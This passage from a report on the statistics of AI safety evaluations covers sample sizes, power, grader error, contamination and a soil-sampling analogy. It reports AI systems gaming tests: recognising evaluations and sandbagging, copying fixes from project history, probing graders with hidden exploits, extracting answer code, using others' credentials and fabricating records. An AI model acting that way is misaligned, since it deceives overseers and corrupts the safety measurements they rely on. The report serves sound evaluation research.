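Ordinary prompts often aren't independent either. People who build a test suite commonly write a limited number of templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and r is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

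If a suite of 500 prompts has families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9. The suite then counts as about 263 independent prompts, and a clean run bounds the harm rate at 1.1% instead of 0.6%. With 25 prompts per family, the design effect is 3.4, the suite counts as about 147 prompts, and the bound is 2.0%.

This is a shortcut, because the design effect describes how much an average score varies, not the chance of seeing no failures. For the bound, Kaur recommends modeling the dependence directly, such as with a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate differ between families. That model would give bounds of about 0.85% and 1.2% in these two cases. The shortcut overcorrects here, but ignoring the families would be a worse mistake.

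The correlation varies widely between test suites. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for problems from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 problems from each. The design effect implies that the 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from 5 to 10 problems per template, with the same templates, lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

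On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from just two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Neither figure applies to a biology test. Qiu ran one small model on the maths problems, and on the programming tasks the correlation differed from system to system. But a developer can estimate the correlation for its own test from earlier runs. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new one nearly as well as results from ten. For a test suite with no earlier runs, Qiu suggests a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

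A developer that ignores the correlation will report far too much certainty. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying its width by the square root of the design effect largely fixed this for the average success rate on a single attempt. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the widened interval still contained the true value only 76% of the time. That is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can usually try more than once.

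Running the same prompt again is an extreme case of related trials. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, running 50 questions ten times each produces 500 results that are about as informative as 91 independent ones. More reruns of those 50 questions can't raise that number above 100.

Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. Kaur looked at nine such disclosures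 and found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one harm measure. None of the nine reported the correlation.

### Comparing two models, or two groups of people

Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes many more trials than bounding the harm rate of one model. Suppose the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. With 299 prompts each, they would fail on about 3 and 1.5, and chance could easily reverse the order. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% error limit, Kaur calculates that each model needs 3,679 prompts, or 7,358 in total. The models would then fail on about 37 and 18 prompts. The difference between those counts has a standard deviation of about 7, so the test would usually detect the expected gap of about 18.

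The eight suites do badly by this standard. In Kaur's simulations of the same 1% and 0.5% rates, power ranged from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench, with AdvBench at 23%. A simpler approximation gives figures within about one percentage point of these. A developer that halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% and tested with AdvBench would fail to show the improvement more than three times in four, even though AdvBench is large enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

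Running both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because some prompts are harder than others and a paired comparison cancels out much of that difference. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends paired methods for this reason. But even if the new model failed only on prompts that the old one had also failed, the test would still need about 1,300 prompts for 80% power.

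Trials with people become expensive when they need large groups. Under the filter plan's error limits of 1% and 20%, the trial needs roughly 1,400 people in each group if 20% of novices would complete the procedure with 2021 tools. It needs only about 350 in each group if the developer widens the gray region from 5–10 points of extra help to 0–10, but the developer must then accept that it may often filter a model that gives only slight help. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gray region's width, so doubling the width cuts the number to about a quarter.

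Most trials start from the opposite presumption, that the model gives no help, and look for evidence that it does. A small trial will often find "no significant difference" even when the model is dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful help, therefore calls for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which takes about 75% more participants than the customary 80% power. It also calls for equivalence tests, which support a claim of safety only if the data show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. These tests put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as in EPA's incinerator example.

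### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the presumption that a model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold and works out when the data justify rejecting it. They report that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims implied. A developer can reduce the average number of trials by letting the results determine when to stop. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a version of the sequential probability ratio test that does this, and they say it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

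Suppose a success rate of 1% is dangerous, 0.1% is acceptable, and the developer accepts about a 5% chance of error in each direction. The testers keep a running score that starts at 1. After each harmless trial they multiply it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, because a dangerous model is slightly less likely to produce a harmless result. After each harmful trial they multiply it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. If the score falls to 1/19 they clear the model, and if it reaches 19 they treat it as dangerous. (The 19 comes from dividing 95% by 5%.)

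If no results are harmful, the testers clear the model after 326 trials. One harmful result adds about 254 trials, and two harmful results within the first 185 trials are enough to treat the model as dangerous. A model at the acceptable rate takes about 410 trials on average, about a third fewer than the 628 in a fixed-length plan that meets the same limits. A developer that would have used the 299-trial plan saves no trials, but it avoids wrongly failing a quarter of acceptable models. The test ends much sooner for a very dangerous model. One that produces a harmful result in a tenth of trials will usually reach the upper limit within a few dozen.

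Testers have to set the stopping rule before they begin. Suppose a developer uses the 299-trial plan, sees a failure, blames a glitch and starts again with fresh prompts. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 5% chance of passing any one run, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for the errors that add up when a developer tests many capabilities. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error limit by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and an overall limit of 5%, each test has a limit of 0.5%, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. With a hundred capabilities, it takes 757. When every trial is clean, the correction adds fairly few trials because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the error limit shrinks. The other, the Simes correction, ranks the results and holds only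 the strongest to the full Bonferroni standard.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. This seems to be the opposite advice because the two papers start from different presumptions. A stricter correction makes it harder to clear a model when testers presume that a capability is present, and harder to detect danger when they presume that the model gives no help. A developer should therefore correct strictly in the first case and leniently in the second, where the framework asks for both the corrected and the uncorrected results.

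A developer doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests if it will release a model without safeguards only when the model passes every test. A model with even one dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Developers need the correction if they set each safeguard separately and want to limit the chance of getting any of them wrong.

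For long lists of capabilities, a developer could combine the two techniques. In *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024), Hankin and Bartroff designed sequential tests that limit the expected share of findings that are false, and illustrated them on a British database of drug side effects. In simulations, the tests cut the average sample size by 45% to 65%. Because this method allows some false findings, it suits a first screening better than a decision about a catastrophic harm.

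### Error bars for small test sets

Many evaluations of advanced abilities have only tens of tasks, because experts have to write and grade them. The usual formula for error bars works badly with so few tasks. It gives a range of q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of enough independent results approximately follows a bell curve. If a model fails every task, q is 0 and the error bar has no width.

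Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. The table shows the difference for 20 tasks, the number of recent browser flaws in OpenAI's second test of Astra.

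| Successes in 20 tasks | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |

The main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the usual formula. For small sets of related questions, they found that the standard correction for clustering gave unreliable intervals and that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable ones.

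They prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one because the exact one is usually wider than it needs to be. For a claim that harm is rare, the exact bound is still the better choice. After 520 clean trials, the one-sided Wilson bound would be 0.52%, compared with 0.57% for the exact bound. A model with a true harm rate of 0.52% would have a 6.7% chance of passing all 520 trials, which is more than the 5% the developer meant to allow.

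The right error bar also depends on which tasks the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the test contains only some of those questions, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly in general. A developer choosing safeguards nearly always needs generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the questions in the test.

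NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and how able each AI model is. These require more assumptions but can give narrower intervals from the same data, and they help a developer decide whether to add questions or rerun existing ones. For example, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the tables task varied more between questions and less between reruns of the same question, so new questions would add more than reruns. Reruns would be more useful on the fallacies task, where results varied more from run to run.

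## Errors that more trials do not remove

More trials reduce sampling uncertainty but not evaluation uncertainty. A grader that misses 30% of harmful answers in a hundred trials will miss about 30% in a million, and the error bars will narrow around the wrong rate.

Seven sources of such errors matter most when a developer chooses safeguards. The direction of the error often depends on whether the test measures a dangerous ability or the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses harmful requests and stays within its instructions.

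| Source of error | On a test of ability, the system looks | On a test of conduct, the system looks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Safer | Safer |
| Unsuitable test software | Usually safer | Either |
| Tasks that stand in poorly for real harm | Either | Either |
| Faulty tasks | Safer if they reject good answers, more dangerous if they accept bad ones | Either |
| Contamination from training data | More dangerous | Safer |
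| Grader error | Either | Either |
| Recognition of the test | Safer if the model holds back | Either |

### Weak elicitation and test software

Testers understate an ability when they give a model fewer attempts, worse tools or less skilled prompting than a determined user would. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example from Google DeepMind. On its only test of AI research ability, the company first allowed one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

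Allowing more attempts can raise a score sharply without any change in the model. A model that passes a task in 15% of independent attempts has a 73% chance of passing at least once in eight. The right number of attempts to allow depends on the user. An attacker who can see at once whether an exploit works can try dozens and keep the best, while a novice in a laboratory might lose weeks on each wrong answer. Testers can check for weak elicitation by plotting the score against attempts, time and tools. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

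The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work it keeps in view. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that humans can solve. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Testing on more environments would have made each score more precise but would not have removed the 37-point gap between them.

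ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. A developer choosing safeguards should care more about the 99.9%, because attackers can choose their own harness. The gap could be much smaller or larger on a test of hacking or biology, so the developer has to measure it there by running at least some of the tasks with the best harness an attacker could plausibly build.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, results can also change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple choice to open questions. A developer can rerun a sample of tasks in several formats and report the spread.

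### Tasks that stand in for real harm

Testers can't ask people to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, and the cheapest is a written exam. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research institute Epoch AI found that about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's consisted of closed questions with automatic grading. Epoch AI also sees advantages in such tests, since outsiders can read sample questions and compare scores across companies.

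An exam can overstate or understate the risk a model poses. A model that answers every question about growing viruses may still be little use to a novice with poor laboratory technique, so the exam overstates the risk. But the exam may leave out the help a novice needs most, such as working out why a culture died, and so understate the risk.

Anthropic's exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 came closer to real work by having experts use the model on open-ended projects. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

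These results are hard to combine into a verdict because the time saved has almost doubled while the plans remain poor. Participants also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, so the exercise may have understated the model's capabilities. One scenario still used a substitute, bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind.

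Tests of conduct have the same problem if their prompts don't resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A test that finds no harmful responses therefore puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those tested. But the real queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts might be much closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with, but a developer can compare them with the attempts its own filters have caught.

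In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the results support. The exam on viruses measured whether the model answered correctly. To claim that the model helps novices make a pathogen, a developer also needs evidence that people with those answers get further in a laboratory.

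### Faulty tasks

Even a well-chosen task can be scored incorrectly. OpenAI has audited two sets of programming tasks that it used to track its models' abilities, including for decisions under its Preparedness Framework. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) advised developers to stop using the first set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had examined 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. According to Useful Machines' summary of the audit, 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

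OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If the tests for all 82 rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so flawed tests might have caused most of their remaining failures. Because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 tended to fail, the audit was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions and miss tests that accept incorrect ones.

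OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then found that many of its tasks were broken too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final judgement and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

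Most of the faults lower scores. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions leave out requirements, and some mislead the model. But other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

A developer can't correct for these faults by subtracting a fixed amount. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 that aren't broken. The model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, either because the tests were too lax or because it guessed or had already learned what they required.

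FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has had similar errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong reference answer gets no credit and looks less able than it is.

Faults this common are easy to find. If 30% of tasks are broken, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one. Experts should review successful attempts as well as failed ones, or they will find only the faults that lower the score. OpenAI adds that AI agents have made thorough audits much cheaper. These audits covered public programming and mathematics tests. Private tests of dangerous abilities get less outside scrutiny, so a developer has little reason to assume they contain fewer faults.

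### Answers the model has already seen

A test is contaminated when its answers appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's February audit found this in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects. Contamination makes a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, on a test of ability. It makes a model look less dangerous on a test of conduct, because the model can learn to refuse well-known harmful prompts while still answering new ones.

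A model can also find the answers during the test. In June 2026, the AI coding company Cursor examined how models had passed SWE-bench Pro tasks. Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the public web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the test after finding similar copying.

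Opus had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, much less than one might expect from the 63%. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor estimate of the error, so the developer should block access to the fix and run the test again.

To check for contamination in training data, evaluators can write new tasks of similar difficulty after the training data ends, as OpenAI did with its 20 browser flaws, and compare scores on the old and new tasks. Whether a copied answer should count as a success depends on the claim being tested. An attacker may not care whether the model invented an exploit or found it online, but the difference matters to a developer measuring how much the model adds to a search engine.

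### Correcting for grader error

Experts can't read every answer, so developers often have another AI model grade them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic thinks such graders can overlook harmful information and favour long answers and models from their own company. A grader might pass a dangerous answer because it contains a warning. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging research is probably harder than spotting dangerous instructions, so that figure may not apply to a developer's own grader.

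If the developer knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result. Here sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real harm and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

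true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 70% sensitivity flags 4% of answers. The true rate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 4.3% |
| 98% | 2.9% |
| 97% | 1.5% |
| 96% | 0% |

At 98% specificity, about 29 of every 1,000 answers are harmful. The grader flags 21 of them and 19 harmless ones. At 96%, false alarms alone would produce all 40 flags. The grader makes the model look less safe than it is when specificity is below 98.75%, and safer when it is above. If the formula gives a negative rate, either chance has produced unusually few flags or the assumed specificity is too low.

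Estimating specificity this precisely takes a lot of expert time. If experts label 200 answers as harmless and the grader wrongly flags 4 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 95% to 99%, and the true harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.6%. With 2,000 answers and 40 false alarms, the range narrows to between 1.9% and 3.7%. (Both ranges treat the 4% and the 70% as exact.)

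Having experts read the flagged answers is usually cheaper. If they find that 21 of the 40 are harmful, the developer divides 21 by the sensitivity of 0.7 and gets 30 harmful answers in 1,000, or 3%. This calculation doesn't use the specificity, but the developer still has to estimate the sensitivity by giving the grader answers that experts already know to be harmful.

Anthropic advises researchers who study AI and wellbeing to calibrate graders against expert labels, report how well they agree, consider using a different model for grading, and read some transcripts by hand. When harm is rare, even a useless grader can agree with experts on most answers. With a true rate of 2.9%, the grader in the example agrees with experts on 97.2% of answers, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 97.1%. The developer should therefore report sensitivity and specificity rather than overall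 agreement alone, and measure them again for each new model because its harmful answers may be harder to spot.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently from how it would in real use. It may behave worse, although people tend to assume it would behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes some models that often engaged in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself instead of just doing the task. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look more dangerous. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI could use the scores to compare models. But a developer can't use such a test to measure the actual rate of misbehaviour.

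On tests of dangerous abilities, the main worry is that a model will hold back and look safer than it is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible, whether a person tells the model to underperform or it does so for its own reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also concedes that its measures of recognition are imperfect, which makes recognition harder to correct for than grader error, where experts can label a sample of answers.

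The best available check is to compare tests with real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, another model simulates the tools' replies from a record of the original session. Inconsistent replies can still reveal the simulation to the agent. An environment that seemed real to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, so a developer has to repeat the comparison for each generation.

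Monitoring live use avoids the artificial setting, but OpenAI notes that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI also has AI agents search for failures by altering tasks and adapting to the model's responses. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. They can prove that a failure exists but can't show how common it is, because the agents deliberately look for failures.

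### Positive controls and discrimination

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues that finding no bad motives in a model lowers the estimated risk only if the assessment reliably detects such motives. The same is true of any null result, so testers need a positive control, a model known to have the ability or tendency they are testing for.

The control, a model known to have the ability, goes through the same prompts, software, tasks and grader as the new model. If testers find the ability in 18 of 20 independent runs, their estimated catch rate is 90%. That figure already accounts for misses caused by weak elicitation, broken tasks and grader mistakes, so testers don't need to estimate each error separately. They also need the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same procedure reports the ability in a model that lacks it.

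The gap between these two rates determines how much a null result is worth, and Kaur calls it discrimination. It can be expressed in bits:

bits per null result = log₂[(1 − false-alarm rate)/(1 − catch rate)].

Each bit of evidence from a null result halves the odds that the model is dangerous. The skilled campaign described earlier succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a null result from it provides log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. A null result from a procedure that succeeds against 90% of both provides no bits. Readers cannot tell these procedures apart if a developer reports only how often its attacks succeed.

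The regulator in the loss-ratio example needed to divide the odds by 100, which takes 6.6 bits of evidence. Two independent null results from the better procedure give only 6.3 bits, so the regulator would need three.

If a test succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the Wilson interval for its catch rate is 70% to 97%. At 70%, a null result provides only 1.6 bits of evidence, half as much as at 90%. More runs would narrow the interval for that control, but other dangerous models may be harder to catch, so a developer learns more from several different controls. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because doing so requires a model that testers know to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for that rate, which is cautious because it understates the evidence from a null result.

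GPT-5.6 Sol was close to a positive control for OpenAI's honeypot tests, because it attacked the honeypots 56% of the time. If a well-behaved model never attacks and the tests are independent, each test in which Astra doesn't attack divides the odds that it shares Sol's tendency by 2.3. This assumes that Astra would be as easy to catch as Sol, the older model. If Astra recognises tests more often and holds back, 56% is too high an estimate of how often a test would catch it, and its clean record is weaker evidence.

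A control also can't show that the tasks are a poor proxy for real harm. If the developer chooses a model as its control because that model passes a virology exam, a high catch rate confirms only that the exam detects models that pass virology exams.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations based on the company's own experience. It covers tests of conduct, which it defines by whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. According to Ryan, its three priorities are to define what to measure before testing, to validate AI graders against human judgement and to report uncertainty.

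Defining the question includes deciding whether to observe behaviour or find out what caused it. A developer that wants to know whether a filter reduces harmful answers should test the same model with and without it, since a comparison with last year's model would mix the filter's effect with the effects of every other change. Anthropic also recommends that measurement specialists work with subject experts, such as psychologists or biologists, who can judge what a good response looks like.

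A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test of refusals but fail people who need support. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate work while withholding operational details that would enable harm.

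The company has also tightened controls on its test environments after models went beyond their intended limits. It temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need that access. These changes make testing safer but less like real use, so a developer that does the same should allow for internet-dependent abilities that its tests may miss.

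Anthropic also warns against relying on single prompts, because people often extract harmful information gradually. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

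This rule catches harm that a single-prompt test would miss, but it also fails more harmless conversations. If the grader judges each response separately and wrongly fails 2% of harmless ones, it will fail about 10% of harmless five-response conversations, assuming its errors are independent. A developer using the rule should calibrate the grader on whole conversations and report their length, because a model has more chances to fail in longer ones.

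## Comparing sampling uncertainty with evaluation uncertainty

A developer choosing between a few hundred more trials and a better test needs to know whether sampling uncertainty or evaluation uncertainty is larger. Analytical chemists face a similar choice. If a report on contaminated land gives the wrong figure for lead, the soil may have come from an unusual spot, or the laboratory may have measured it badly. Chemists routinely estimate how much each contributes to the error, because a better instrument won't help much if most of the error comes from where the soil was collected.

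### The duplicate method

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is the duplicate method, described in *Measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2019), a chemistry guide by Eurachem and CITAC. The sampler randomly picks about a tenth of the places under study, but at least eight, and takes two samples at each, following the same instructions from slightly different starting points. The laboratory then analyses each sample twice without knowing which results belong together, so each place yields four results.

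Two analyses of the same sample can differ only because of the analysis. The averages of two samples from the same place differ mostly because of the sampling, with a little analytical error left over. If d is the difference between two analyses of one sample, and D is the difference between the averages of two samples from one place, then

analytical variance = average of d²/2

sampling variance = average of D²/2 − (analytical variance)/2.

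The two variances add up to the variance of a single measurement.

Eurachem's example is a nine-hectare site where a developer might build housing. Investigators divided it into 100 squares, each 30 metres across, and took a soil sample from each to compare its lead content with a limit of 450 milligrams per kilogram. In ten of the squares, they took a second sample three metres from the first. In one of those ten, the laboratory measured each sample twice, getting 662 and 702 for the first and 238 and 246 for the second. The two readings for each sample were close together, but the first sample was well above the limit and the second was well below it.

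Over the ten squares, the average lead content was 297 milligrams per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 124 for sampling and 11 for analysis. Eurachem used a calculation that limits the influence of extreme results; the formulas above give 135 and 18. Chemists usually quote twice the standard deviation as a percentage of the result. Here that is 83.3% for sampling, 7.5% for analysis and 83.6% for both together. Sampling accounts for 99.2% of the measurement variance, so eliminating analytical error would lower the uncertainty only from 83.6% to 83.3%, while averaging four samples from each square would halve it.

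The split between sampling and analytical uncertainty depends on the material. When Eurachem applied the same method to nitrate in lettuces, the sampling uncertainty was 14.5% and the analytical uncertainty was 7.6%. The remedy was still to improve the sampling, by combining 40 heads in each sample instead of 10.

### What corresponds to soil and laboratory in an AI evaluation

Choosing the tasks for an AI evaluation is like taking soil samples, and running the model and grading its answers is like analyzing those samples in a laboratory. Each stage can produce random errors, which differ from one measurement to the next, and biases, which push every result in the same direction.

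| Error in a soil survey | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Do duplicates reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead varies from spot to spot | Success varies from task to task | Yes |
| Repeated analyses of one sample differ | Repeated runs of one task differ | Yes |
| Samplers can't reach part of the site | The tasks leave out part of what real harm requires | No |
| Extraction leaves some lead in the soil | Weak elicitation leaves some ability unused | No |

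Sampling uncertainty covers the errors that duplicates reveal, and evaluation uncertainty covers the rest. For example, if the laboratory's acid always leaves a tenth of the lead behind, all four results from a square will be a tenth too low but will still agree with one another.

A developer could copy the method by having two people independently write a task for each skill, then running the model several times on each task. Two runs per task would reveal little if the only possible results are pass and fail. Like NIST's statistical models, the method would show whether to add more tasks or run the existing ones more times.

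Chemists check an analysis for bias by measuring reference materials, whose content a trusted body has certified. The laboratory in the lead survey analysed six such materials, and its results were about 3.4% too low. Allowing for this bias raised the analytical uncertainty from 7.5% to 10.5%, but raised the total uncertainty only from 83.6% to 83.9%.

AI developers have no reference material as good as a certified soil. Testers know that a positive control has an ability, but rarely how much of it, and there is no agreed unit for something like "help to a novice". Unlike soil, an AI system can also recognise a test and behave differently.

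The relative sizes of the errors may differ as well. Eurachem considers it often safe to neglect bias because it is small compared with the variation across the ground being sampled. A developer can't assume the same about its tests, since changing only the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

### Adding the two kinds of error

Eurachem combines random error and bias by adding their squares, though it notes that chemists have not agreed on the best method. For an average score on n independent tasks, this gives

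total error = √(variance/n + bias²).

Statisticians call this the root mean square error. The variance measures how much results differ from task to task. For pass-or-fail tasks it is p(1 − p), where p is the average score.

Suppose a model could pass 40% of tasks with the best prompting and tools, but averages only 30% with the testers' weaker set-up. The bias is 10 percentage points, and the variance per task is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. With 100 tasks, the random error is 4.6 points and the total error is 11.0. With 1,000 tasks, the random error falls to 1.4 points, but the total error only falls to 10.1. With 100 tasks and half the bias, the total error would be about 7 points.

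Adding tasks also makes the error bars more misleading. The usual 95% interval would contain the true value of 40% about 45% of the time with 100 tasks, but almost never with 1,000.

Random error and bias are equal when the number of tasks is n = variance/bias². At a score of 30%, that happens at 21 tasks for a 10-point shortfall, 84 tasks for a 5-point shortfall, and 2,100 tasks for a 1-point shortfall. A developer that knows the size and direction of a bias should correct for it, as with grader error. The formula applies to the bias that remains after correction, which the developer can only estimate.

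### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR (2026) encountered both kinds of uncertainty in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

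The model often cheated. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

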